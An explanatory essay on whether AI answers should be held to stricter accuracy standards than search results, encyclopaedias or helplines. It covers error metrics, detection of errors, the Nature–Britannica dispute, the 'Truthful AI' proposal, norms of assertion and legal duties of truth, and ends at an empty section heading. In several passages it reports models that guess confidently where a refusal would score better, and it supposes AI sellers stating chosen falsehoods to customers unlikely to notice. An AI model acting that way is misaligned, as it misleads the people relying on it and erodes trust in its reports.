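# Should AI answers be held to higher accuracy standards than the sources they replace?

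## Comparative and absolute standards of accuracy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers by predicting one word after another from patterns in the text they were trained on. Many people now ask them questions they used to take to a search engine, a newspaper, an official website, a helpline or a doctor. For example, a traveller to Jamaica who wants to know what year the Bob Marley Museum opened could use a search engine and open one link or compare several, or ask a chatbot and get a sentence with a year in it.

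Both an AI answer and its sources can mislead a reader. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, a news report in The Decoder, describes an error in one of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The summary said a museum opened in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. It drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page, which contained conflicting information. A traveller who read those pages could also have concluded that the year was 1987, but would have had some chance of noticing the conflict, which a one-sentence answer with a single year doesn't show.

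Under a comparative standard, an AI answer is acceptable if it is at least as accurate as the source it replaces, meaning the one the person would otherwise have used, such as a page of search results, a newspaper or a helpline. Under an absolute standard, an AI answer must meet a fixed level of accuracy, regardless of how accurate the replaced source is. An AI can meet either standard while failing the other. If search results mislead people 20% of the time, an AI that errs 15% of the time meets the comparative standard but fails an absolute limit of 5%. If a helpline errs 1% of the time, an AI that errs 3% of the time meets the 5% limit but leaves callers worse off.

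The case for the comparative standard is that people choose between an AI answer and whatever other sources are at hand, not between an AI answer and the truth. Withholding an AI that makes fewer errors than search results leaves them with the search results. The Decoder makes the same point about the study it covers, which did not test whether users would have found better answers through ordinary search. However, the replaced source is hard to identify, because one traveller would have read Wikipedia, another would have asked a forum, and a third would not have looked for an answer. The comparative standard also sets a low bar when the replaced source is poor.

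An absolute standard does not require guessing what people would otherwise have done, but somebody has to set the level. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) notes that tolerance for error varies between fields and suggests that researchers study how people negotiate an "acceptable error" in each. Shao also treats AI errors as a distinct form of misinformation, because no communicator intends or believes them. That distinction may call for different remedies, but it does not by itself justify a stricter level, since a traveller given the wrong year is equally misinformed whatever the source.

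### What counts as wrong

Both standards use an error rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong under a stated definition of wrong. The choice of definition can decide the result. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and counts wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. The last two rows below are calculated from the first three.

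| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini gives slightly more right answers than the other model, but nearly three times as many wrong ones. Similarly, in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how much models know about a wide range of entities, two small models each matched the reference description 38.8% of the time, but one was wrong on 30.0% of questions and the other on 58.7%. The first made fewer errors because it declined to answer more often. Three other models declined about half the questions, which makes them less useful to anyone who needs an answer.

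The measure in the table's last row is close to the "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test of factual recall. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partial or declined. The most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of questions right, but a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model could do well on this measure while answering very few questions correctly, as long as it declined nearly all the others.

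In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the choice between answering and refusing depend on how serious an error would be. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which beats a refusal only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy scores, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. No single penalty suits every question because some errors are more harmful than others. In their example, a made-up capacity limit for an elevator is worse than a made-up expansion of an acronym. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty alongside each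 SimpleQA question, all four leading models they tested scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

The threshold L/(1 + L) sets an absolute standard that is stricter where errors do more damage, but it assumes that a person who gets no answer from the AI ends up with nothing. Suppose instead that the person falls back on a replaced source that is right with probability q, and that an error from either source does the same damage. The AI's answer is then worth having when p − (1 − p)L > q − (1 − q)L, which reduces to p > q. The penalty L cancels out, leaving the comparative standard. Much of the disagreement between the two standards is therefore a factual one about what people do when the AI does not answer.

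Factual errors are easier to count than other defects in an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) distinguishes plain factual errors, such as naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, from several defects that a fact-checker may miss. An answer can cite a source that does not exist or credit a claim to the wrong one. Even when every sentence is true, it can leave out context that changes the meaning of a complex matter, or suggest that experts agree when they do not. Graders can find missing context in a test of medical questions if they look for it, but they will find hardly any in a test of questions like the museum's opening year.

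Whether citations support an answer should be measured separately from whether the answer is correct. An answer is grounded if its linked sources fully support what it says. If a museum opened in 1986, an AI that answers "1986" and links to a page that never mentions the date is correct but ungrounded, while one that answers "1987" and links to a mistaken travel blog is grounded but wrong. A list of search results makes no claim about the museum, so it can't be ungrounded, though the pages it links to can make unsupported claims. Anyone comparing AI answers with search results has to decide whether a correct but unsupported answer counts against the AI, and that decision may affect which one ranks higher.

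### Errors that people believe

A wrong answer that the reader spots and discards does little harm beyond the lost time. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong answers that the user notices and does not accept. Suppose a source gives 100 answers and has an error rate of e. Then 100e of the answers are wrong, users notice 100ed of those, and the rest survive as false beliefs. Dividing by 100 gives the residual error, the share of answers that are wrong and still believed:

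r = e(1 − d)

A hypothetical example shows how users' ability to notice errors affects the comparison. If links are wrong 20% of the time and users notice half of the errors, they believe a wrong answer 10% of the time (0.20 × 0.50). If users notice only 10% of an AI's errors, its error rate would have to be about 11% (0.10/0.90) for them to believe wrong answers equally often.

| Source (all figures invented) | Error rate | Detection rate | Wrong and believed, per 100 answers |
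|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| AI, less accurate | 15% | 10% | 13.5 |
| AI at break-even | 11.1% | 10% | 10 |
| AI, more accurate | 9% | 10% | 8.1 |

The AI with a 15% error rate is more accurate than the links but leaves more people misinformed. It would pass a comparative standard based only on error rates.

In general, an AI with detection rate d₁ matches a replaced source with error rate e₀ and detection rate d₀ when its own error rate is e₀(1 − d₀)/(1 − d₁). If people noticed AI errors as often as errors in the links, the break-even point would return to 20%, and comparing accuracy alone would be enough. If they noticed 60% of AI errors, the AI could be wrong 25% of the time and still break even. So in this example, the argument for holding the AI to a higher standard depends entirely on people noticing a smaller share of its errors, and it would reverse if they noticed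 a larger share. Even if users believed everything the AI told them, an AI that errs less than 10% of the time would leave fewer false beliefs than these links, because believed errors cannot outnumber errors.

One reason to expect a gap is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It leads to overreliance, which is accepting wrong AI answers; the opposite fault, underreliance, is rejecting right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found both. Participants who saw neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and only 67.2% of right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, and they warn against generalising from the pattern. Another reason is that some mistakes are harder for users to spot. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people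 are best placed to correct an AI when its mistakes overlap little with their own. Even careful users will detect few of an AI's errors if they would make the same ones themselves.

Detection may also fall as accuracy rises. Li and colleagues call this an "accuracy paradox", in which people see a good record, assume the next answer is right too, and stop checking. Suppose an AI's error rate drops from 20% to 12%, but its users now notice a tenth of its errors instead of half. Residual error rises from 10% to 10.8%. Li and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they do not measure the effect. The effect also has a limit. Once the new error rate is below the old residual error, 10% in this example, residual error cannot rise, even if users notice no errors at all. Li and colleagues also worry about error rates as low as 0.1% or 0.2% in law and medicine, where users would struggle to tell the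 rare false answer from the rest. At rates that low, their case has to rest on how much damage a single false belief does.

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) includes that effort in a formal model. A user either accepts the AI's recommendation or works the problem out alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and working alone loses a further λ points for the effort. A user who is right with probability a when working alone should accept the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a user who never errs alone but loses half a point to effort each time, this threshold is 75% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 9.

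The rule works only if the system's stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A confidence display (any wording, number or colour that shows how sure the system is) could then direct users to the answers that need checking. Bansal and colleagues show that under these assumptions the most accurate AI need not give the best joint result. On one artificial data set, a system lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy but raised the expected payoff from 0.524 to above 0.6, because it gave correct, confident answers in more of the cases where users would rely on it. On the four real data sets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths, the payoff that users would actually have received fell. The results prove that accuracy and joint payoff can conflict, but they are weak evidence that giving up accuracy helps in practice.

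### What the formula leaves out

Residual error counts every false belief equally, whether it is a wrong year for a museum or a wrong dose for a child. Two sources with the same residual error can therefore do very different amounts of harm. The natural fix is to sort errors by severity and weight each class by the harm it does, but that requires agreement on the weights.

The formula also yields only a rate, which doesn't show how many people receive the same error. Ten readers who consult ten different pages may pick up ten different mistakes, and some will find out when they compare notes. If an AI gives all ten the same wrong year, their agreement looks like confirmation, although a shared error is easier to correct at the source once somebody finds it. The number of false beliefs also depends on how many questions people ask. If an AI's ease of use leads people to ask 200 questions instead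 of 100, a residual error rate of 8.1% produces 16.2 false beliefs, compared with 10 from the links at a 10% error rate.

The formula leaves out right answers that people reject. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users of the more accurate AI in the table reject a fifth of its 91 right answers out of general distrust, while users of links reject a twentieth of their 80. The AI's users end up with about 73 true beliefs and the links' users with 76, even though the AI's users have fewer false ones. A warning label that makes people more suspicious of everything could produce this outcome while lowering residual error.

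The AI also answers questions that would otherwise go unanswered. Suppose a quarter of people who face a page of links give up. Of 100 questions, 75 get an answer from the links, 60 right and 15 wrong, and people believe 7.5 of the wrong ones. The AI answers all 100, 91 right and 9 wrong, and people believe 8.1 of the wrong ones. The AI therefore leads to slightly more false beliefs and many more right answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is relative to not knowing, which is L above.

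### Wikipedia against Britannica

A dispute over two encyclopaedias in 2005 and 2006 shows what a comparative test involves and where critics will attack it. The journal Nature compared the science coverage of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the established work, with that of Wikipedia, a four-year-old encyclopaedia that anyone could edit. Jim Giles reported the result in December 2005 in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*.

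Nature's news staff sent experts 50 pairs of entries from the Wikipedia and Britannica websites, covering a wide range of disciplines. Each expert reviewed one pair for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, without knowing which entry came from which encyclopaedia. From the 42 usable reviews, the staff counted 162 faults in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or roughly four per entry against three. Only eight were serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, with four in each encyclopaedia. The pair on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had the most errors, with 19 in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Nature concluded that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica.

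The count for Britannica probably surprised many readers more. Michael Twidale, an information scientist whom Giles quoted, said the findings were a reminder that "we have an 18-carat standard, not a 24-carat one". Both works, including Britannica, which people used to judge the other, would have failed an absolute standard of zero errors.

*Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a commentary on the data, found that the two encyclopaedias' error counts were positively correlated across topics (0.574), either because some topics are harder to write about or because some reviewers are pickier. Neither difference could favour one encyclopaedia, because every reviewer read both entries on a topic. If separate groups of experts had reviewed each encyclopaedia, one strict group could have skewed the result.

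In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction and objected to the material Nature had used. Some texts came from Britannica's yearbooks, and one from its encyclopaedia for students. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and then criticised it for omissions. For the aldol reaction, an organic chemistry topic, Nature had joined passages from two articles with text it wrote itself. Britannica also complained that Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims, that dozens of the supposed errors were differences of opinion, and that the total counted minor errors together with serious ones. Nature's own figures weakened the claim that Wikipedia "comes close", since they showed a third more inaccuracies in Wikipedia than in Britannica.

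Nature (2006) refused to retract its article. It replied that it had set out to compare what the two websites offered, and that a search of Britannica's site returned yearbook and student articles alongside the main encyclopaedia. It had used excerpts from both encyclopaedias. A longer Nature reply conceded that the aldol text, which had been pieced together, may have confused its reviewer, but noted that two of the text's four faults were factual errors regardless. The original article had reported serious errors separately, and Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 points. Nature admitted that it had not verified the reviewers' claims, but said the reviewers did not know which encyclopaedia each article came from, so their mistakes would have affected both alike.

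That last answer is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Nature drew. Suppose the reviewers wrongly raised 40 points against each work. The true counts would then be 122 for Wikipedia and 83 for Britannica. The gap would still be 39, but Wikipedia's excess would grow from about a third to nearly a half, making "comes close" harder to defend. Blinding does more to keep the direction of a comparison reliable than its proportions, and it doesn't make either count reliable on its own, so nobody could use the figure of 123 to decide whether Britannica met an absolute standard. Blinding also doesn't prevent bias in the choice of texts, because Nature's staff knew the sources when they made the selection. If they cut more from Britannica's long articles than from Wikipedia's, reviewers would find more omissions in Britannica. Britannica's objection to the excerpts is therefore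 stronger than its objection to the unchecked reviewers. Removing only the points that Britannica disputed would be no fairer, unless somebody had challenged Wikipedia's 162 in the same way.

The test also counted faults per entry, which differs considerably from the share of questions a reader would get wrong, because most readers want one fact and never see the other errors. Its reviewers were specialists who had agreed to look for mistakes, so the test did not show how many of the 285 faults an ordinary reader of either encyclopaedia would have noticed.

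## The proposal to hold AI to stricter rules of truth than people

Nature's reviewers applied the same test to both encyclopaedias, but in *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose holding AI systems to a stricter rule of truth than people, and tightening the rule as the technology improves. They wrote about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when GPT-3, a leading language model, was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. They were concerned about later systems that people would trust.

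The proposal distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. An honest AI states only what it believes, while a truthful AI states only what is true or, since no system can manage that, rarely states anything false. An AI that mistakes a plane for a bird and calls it a bird is honest but not truthful. An inspector can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the facts, but checking honesty requires finding out what the system believes. A developer who wanted an AI that could lie could make its workings hard to read. And if training rewards a system both for making a false claim and for believing what it says, the system can earn both rewards by believing the falsehood, and would then pass a check for honesty.

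The rule deliberately covers only false statements, not true ones that mislead or facts that the AI omits. For those, Evans and colleagues rely on follow-up questions, such as "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" A system that had left out something important would then have to admit it, refuse to answer, or make a false statement, which would break the rule. But users have to suspect a problem before they ask, so the method helps least with errors they don't notice.

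### What counts as a negligent falsehood

Even a careful system will sometimes be wrong, and its judges will not always know the truth. The proposed standard therefore targets negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Judges would have to find both that the statement is too likely to be false, given everything known by the time they decide, and that an AI could feasibly have recognised this when it made the statement. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood depends on the field and on the confidence expressed, so a claim that is probably true can still fail if the AI presents it as certain.

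The AI-written summary that gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum shows how this would work. Its sources disagreed, so judges would ask how comparable systems would have answered from the same pages. If most would have answered 1986 or mentioned the conflict, stating 1987 without qualification was negligent. If every available source had given 1987, the answer would have been false but not negligent.

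Judges would compare the AI with its contemporaries because a test based on each system's own ability would reward companies for releasing weak ones. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an AI that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems would have described the hats more accurately or admitted that they did not know. This comparison fails if every seller has the same incentive to let its AI exaggerate, because no system would then be unusually inaccurate. Judges could instead build a benchmark group of AI systems that score each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A statement would be negligent if both the judges and the benchmark scored it below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a statement that the judges score at 0.1 and the benchmark at 0.2 is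 negligent. If the benchmark had scored it at 0.8, it would be an error but not negligent, because AI of its time could not have caught it.

Scores also help with ambiguity. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain" is true if "biggest" means tallest, but false if it means largest by volume. If nine in ten listeners take it to mean tallest, the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. On disputed questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, judges would penalise confident answers on either side and allow tentative ones.

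Judges could rate a whole system by averaging the degree of falsehood of its statements, with each statement scored as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ. Two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one obvious falsehood when a is 1, but it takes eight when a is 3. Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise steeply in this way because they expect the worst falsehoods to cause much of the harm. However, the formula measures distance from the truth, not harm, so an absurd date for a museum scores worse than a slightly wrong dose for a child unless the judges set separate standards for each field.

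The judging would fall to certifiers, who would test systems before release, and adjudicators, who would rule on statements challenged afterwards. Certifiers need full access to the system and many realistic conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 produces a negligent falsehood, they need thousands to estimate the rate, and simulated users may not behave like real ones. Adjudicators see real conversations, but only if somebody has recorded the statement and its context. They could run a quick automatic check first and save full investigations for uncertain cases. But a challenge depends on a user noticing the error or somebody searching the records for it.

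Either body might belong to a government or an industry, or be decentralised like Wikipedia. Its judges need to understand a topic at least as well as the AI they are judging. In 2021, groups of human experts could do so on almost any question, but Evans and colleagues expected that to end as AI improved. Judges would then have to use trusted AI systems to check untrusted ones.

### A standard that moves with the technology

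Under this standard, judges compare each AI with other AI systems rather than with the source it replaces. Suppose a helpline is wrong 1% of the time and the best AI systems are wrong 6% of the time. An AI that makes only the errors the best systems make is never negligent under this standard, yet callers who switch to it from the helpline hear six times as many false answers. Now suppose that search results mislead people 20% of the time, one AI is wrong on 15 of 100 questions, and a benchmark AI is wrong on 5 of the same 100. The first AI does better than the search results, but at least 10 of its 15 errors are on questions the benchmark AI got right, so judges could call those errors negligent.

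Evans and colleagues want rules that start lenient and become stricter as truthfulness becomes easier to achieve, so that they do not usually prevent AI from being used. An answer that passed in 2021 could therefore fail a few years later. For uses where a falsehood could do very great harm, they would consider an absolute minimum level of truthfulness that applies whatever AI can currently achieve. They accept that this minimum might keep AI out of those uses altogether for a time.

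The moving standard becomes a comparative one in a common situation, when the person could just as easily have asked a better AI. The better AI is then the source being replaced, and a system that makes avoidable errors leaves the person worse off. The two standards differ when the better system is expensive, unavailable in the person's language or unknown to them.

### Why the rules for AI might be stricter

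Laws against fraud, perjury and defamation often require an intention to deceive, proof of harm or both. Evans and colleagues argue that such laws would lose force if applied to AI, because it is unclear whether a system intends anything. Personal liability would also be a weaker deterrent. An employee asked to lie to customers risks punishment and may refuse or tell a journalist, while an AI has nothing to lose and no reason to report its owner. The owner can also claim that the falsehood was an accident. A single system could hold millions of private conversations, telling falsehoods only to people who know too little about the subject to notice.

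Supporters of the proposal also expect strict rules to be less burdensome when applied to AI. They expect AI to eventually make fewer mistakes than human experts in many fields. Developers might build systems that cannot lie even when their owners tell them to, whereas nobody can make an employee incapable of lying. Judges could check recorded AI statements automatically, but recording everything people say would be intolerable. A ban on AI falsehoods would also restrict freedom of speech and privacy less than a ban on human ones. For example, it would be oppressive to forbid people from telling a friend that a bad haircut looks good, but an AI under the same rule could decline to comment.

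Concern for users' privacy weakens the argument that AI answers are cheap to check. To interpret an answer, an adjudicator will often need a record that includes the user's question, which may concern an illness or a debt. Evans and colleagues suggest that automated evaluation could protect privacy, but somebody still has to store the record in case of a challenge.

Most of these reasons concern falsehoods that an AI selects because they serve somebody's purpose, such as making a sale. Missing intent and plausible denials matter much less for an honest mistake about a museum's opening year. The case for a stricter rule on ordinary mistakes rests on scale, the low cost of compliance and the difficulty of telling mistakes from selected falsehoods, which judges would not have to do if the rule covered both.

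Evans and colleagues argue that such a rule is needed even though AI companies compete for customers who want accurate answers, because customers can't pay to avoid errors they don't detect, and part of the benefit of a truthful AI goes to people other than its buyer. They concede that a successful standard would make people trust AI more and therefore act on its remaining errors in more serious matters. They still expect the total harm to fall, and would require extra checks where the stakes are high.

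### The norms people apply to one another

Whether the proposal is stricter than the standards for people depends on what people demand of each other. Philosophers have debated which norm governs assertion, the act of stating something as true. Timothy Williamson defends the knowledge norm, under which a person may assert something only if they know it. Since nobody can know a falsehood, every false assertion breaks this norm, however good the speaker's reasons. A weaker truth norm requires only that the statement be true. A justification norm permits any statement the speaker reasonably believes, and a belief norm permits any statement the speaker believes.

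Early experiments favoured the knowledge norm. Kneer and Marsili's *The truth about assertion and retraction* reviews a 2013 study in which the philosopher John Turri described Maria, a watch collector whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex. A dinner guest asks whether she has one. Participants overwhelmingly answered that she should not say yes.

Later researchers found problems with the question. In the story, Maria knew that her inventory contained some mistakes, so she had reason to doubt it. The word "should" is also ambiguous. Saying that Maria should not answer yes can mean that doing so would break a rule, or merely that it would not achieve her aim of telling her guest the truth. When Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment and asked participants what they had meant, most had meant the second. When the researchers reworded the story to bring out the first meaning, most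 participants allowed the false but justified statement.

*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) tested the norms in three languages. In one story, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has since switched to a German one. In another, a traveller asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he answers either from the departures list or on a hunch. The table shows the share of participants who thought that the speaker should make the statement or that making it was appropriate.

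| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: good reasons, but false | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Carlos: good evidence | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Carlos: a hunch | 12% | 7% | 2% |

More people approved of Bob's statement when it was true, but the quality of the evidence mattered far more. Carlos believed what he said in both versions, so participants who objected to the hunch were not objecting to a lie.

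Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that Bob does break the rule and that participants merely excuse him, as one excuses a friend who misses an airport pickup because the car broke down. Kneer and Marsili offer two pieces of evidence against this. When someone breaks a rule blamelessly, about half of people deny that any rule was broken, well below the share who approved of Bob's statement. And when Marsili and Wiegmann let participants answer that the speaker had broken the rule inadvertently, almost none did. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri defends a norm that requires truth. He uses two preregistered experiments to challenge the explanation based on Maria's unreliable inventory and the claim that people ignore truth when they judge whether a statement is justified. Still, the results from three countries make it hard to maintain that people generally forbid each other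 to be wrong.

If the later experiments are right, the proposed standard for AI is closer to the everyday norm than its authors suggest when they contrast it with the law. Under both, speakers may say something false if they had good reason to believe it, but carelessness is wrong even without intent to deceive. The proposal is stricter about white lies, and it would impose formal penalties for statements that would only make a person less credible. It could also require better evidence than people expect of each other, but the experiments don't show how much evidence people expect, because they test only claims based on a departures list or a hunch.

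The everyday norm is stricter in one respect, since participants in Kneer's experiments also rejected statements that were true but unjustified. An AI that guesses a date correctly has not stated a negligent falsehood, because judges who know the date will find the statement true. A person who learned that it was a guess might well object. Testing a whole system would reveal habitual guessing because some of the guesses would be wrong, but judging single statements would not.

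According to *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure* (2026), an experimental study, listeners also expect speakers to indicate that they are relying on reports when their evidence is less direct than the situation suggests. A traveller who asks at a museum's information desk what year the museum opened probably assumes that the clerk's answer comes from the museum's records. If listeners expect the same of AI, a system that takes the year from a travel blog should say so, even when the year is right.

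A research project led by Markus Kneer is studying whether listeners bring the same expectations to AI as to people. The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* describes plans to compare expectations across languages and test how they change with the stakes, the AI's role and the complexity of the system. HERA's *NIHAI*, a progress summary from the project's European funding network, lists four completed papers on related questions. In one, participants facing a hard trade-off were more likely to want an AI than a person to choose the fair option over the one with the greatest total benefit. Studies comparing norms of assertion for chatbots and people are still in preparation. The experiments on Bob and Carlos therefore show what people permit human speakers to say, and extending the results to AI is a guess. Surveys on a related question ask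 what rate of error people would accept from an AI, rather than how they judge a single statement.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

Norms of assertion apply to a chatbot only if it makes assertions, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. A speaker's output must have the function of describing the world, and listeners must be able to sanction the speaker. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but on their view the model still fails the second.

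Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanction requires listeners to keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker to respond to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. People track how reliable a chatbot is, and developers use human ratings to adjust it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that this is not enough. They imagine a thermometer with a feedback button that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Nobody would say that the thermometer had made a claim about the temperature or suffered for getting it wrong. They think a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before it could have interests to damage.

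Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are "proto-asserters", meaning that they do something close to asserting without fully grasping the practice. Unlike thermometers, chatbots can defend a claim, explain it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported. They can also ask questions or tell stories. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day, and they call the toddler a proto-asserter too. This view fits the mixed evidence, but it leaves open how much of the ordinary norm of assertion a proto-asserter should have to meet.

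Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues more firmly, on moral grounds, that present language models do not assert. To assert something in the full sense is to cooperate with a listener, which requires a kind of respect for what the listener is trying to find out. Anyone who shows such respect is owed it in return. People owe no such respect to present language models, so the models cannot be showing it and therefore do not assert. The argument depends mainly on the premise that people owe the models no such respect, so it will not persuade anyone who is unsure what people owe to AI. Others doubt the human-centred definitions of assertion themselves. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists the rival rules of assertion and leaves the question of which ones a machine could follow to future research.

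Whether a chatbot counts as a speaker does not change its error rate or the harm to someone who believes a false answer. Evans and colleagues wrote their standard to apply either way, since judges look only at the statement and at what other systems could have done. Even if a chatbot is no more a speaker than a thermometer, people can still set limits on its errors, as they do for measuring instruments.

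Who owes the user an explanation for a false answer depends on whether chatbots can make assertions. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, points out that assertions create obligations to particular people. If a friend wrongly tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, the friend owes you an apology or an excuse. When a driverless car kills someone, people look for anyone who can be held responsible, but someone who has received a false statement looks to the speaker. A chatbot can produce an apology, but it does not seem able to bear responsibility. One common answer is that the chatbot speaks for the company behind it. Löhr rejects that answer, and Williams and Bayne object that nobody at the company usually approves or even sees what a general-purpose chatbot writes. Löhr concludes that people must either deny that chatbots speak or widen their notion of responsibility,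 and prefers the second. Courts can order a company to pay for a false answer without resolving any of this, but such an order does not give the user someone who will take responsibility for the claim.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Evans and colleagues leave open whether industry bodies or the law should enforce their standard. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find that European law imposes only limited duties of truth, in particular sectors. They propose a general duty to tell the truth for companies that provide language models.

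They target what they call careless speech: plausible and confident answers that contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each such answer may do little damage, but they expect the damage to accumulate in science, education and the shared knowledge of democratic societies. Evans and colleagues would instead start with blatant falsehoods, which any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. Ordinary users probably notice more of these than of subtle errors, so a rule against blatant falsehoods alone could lower the error rate considerably while removing fewer of the errors that people believe. But subtle errors are harder to judge consistently, which makes a legal duty to avoid them harder to enforce.

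Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell model the duty on those in science, education, libraries and archives, where people accept obligations of care that go well beyond what a friend owes in conversation. On this view, an AI should be compared with professionals who supply knowledge, so holding it to a stricter rule than the everyday one requires no special theory about machines. Supporters still have to argue that a general chatbot, which people also use for jokes and letters, has taken on a professional's role. That argument is easiest to make where the company presents the system as a source of facts.

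### Capture and hardened opinion

People have reason to seek control of any body that can rule on what is true. Evans and colleagues themselves raise the comparison with the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic adjudicators, who would rule that its favoured claims were true. Later adjudicators might follow those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that had passed the biased test, and the bias would outlast the government. Even without deliberate manipulation, a mistaken consensus could become entrenched if adjudicators penalised AI systems for questioning it.

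Their main safeguard is to let an AI state almost any view as long as it adds a suitable caveat. It could say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They also want judges to decide on evidence rather than precedent and to mark many rulings as provisional. They suggest several separate bodies, although they admit this makes it more likely that somebody captures at least one of them.

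The caveats protect dissent less than they seem to. Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant caveats irritating and developers to avoid them. Users would then hear the approved view stated plainly and the alternatives stated with warnings, which could make opinion harder to change even though no view is forbidden. The proposal leaves human speech alone, but this offers less protection as people get more of their information from AI. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want open, democratic processes to shape how providers align their models with the truth. That would make it harder for a group to take control of the process secretly, but a majority can still be wrong about a fact.

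These dangers are greatest on contested subjects, but many of the questions people ask are uncontested, such as what year a museum opened. Evans and colleagues note that much of the benefit they hope for would come from such questions. Controlling a body limited to them would bring less power, though the body would need some way to decide which questions qualify, and that decision could itself become political.

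### The cost of waiting

A strict standard can also do harm by keeping a useful machine out of use. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled road deaths under a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The early start saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and in some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over the long term. Slightly safer cars prevent some deaths straight away, and experience on the road helps to improve them sooner.

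The argument also applies to AI answers, but with a different threshold. Deaths per mile measure the harm from both kinds of driver, but the number of false beliefs a source leaves depends on how many of its errors users notice as well as how many it makes. In the earlier invented example, users notice a much smaller share of an AI's errors than of errors in links, so an AI with 10% fewer errors would leave 16.2 false beliefs per 100 answers, compared with 10 for the links. The AI would need about 44% fewer errors to match the links.

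Developers are also less certain to learn from an AI's false answers than from car crashes. Investigators can examine the wreckage to find out what went wrong in a crash, but a developer can't correct a false answer that nobody notices. Early release may therefore improve an AI more slowly than the car model would suggest, unless somebody checks a sample of its answers.

On the other hand, an AI can meet a strict rule before it is reliable on every question, by answering those it handles reliably and declining the rest or stating its doubts. Evans and colleagues rely on this when they argue that severe falsehoods are avoidable. This reduces the drawbacks of a strict rule but does not remove them, because a person whom the AI turns away still has to find an answer elsewhere.

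The harm from waiting is therefore a stronger objection to their fixed minimum for very harmful errors than to the moving part of their standard, which requires only what AI can already achieve. They argue that where AI cannot yet avoid very harmful errors, it is better not to use it. That follows only if people have something better to turn to. A parent who can't reach a doctor at night might, without AI, rely on an internet forum. If the forum is wrong more often than the AI, in equally dangerous ways, and the parent is no better at spotting its mistakes, then withholding the AI until it meets the minimum puts the child at greater risk.

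## Google's AI Overviews: one answer in place of a list of links

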